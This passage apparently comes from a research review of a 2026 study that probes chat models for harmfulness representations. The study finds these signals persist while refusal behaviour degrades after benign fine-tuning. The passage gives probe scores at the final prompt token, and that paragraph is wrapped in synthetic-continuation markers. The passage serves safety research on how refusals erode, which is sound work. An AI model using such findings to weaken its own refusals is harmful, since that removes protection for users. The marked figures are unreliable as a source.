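*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to the fairer test. It trains linear and nonlinear probes to detect harmful requests in chat models, then applies them to the same models after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Measured at the request itself, both probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as they had in the original models. The signal stayed linear even in models that had begun to refuse less.

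At the last token of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues' method finds the refusal direction, the separation in these weakened models fell to 0.38 for the linear probe and 0.51 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe therefore detected some signal that the linear one missed. But a linear probe retrained on each fine-tuned model reached 0.67, so finding a new direction recovered more of the signal than allowing for nonlinearity did.
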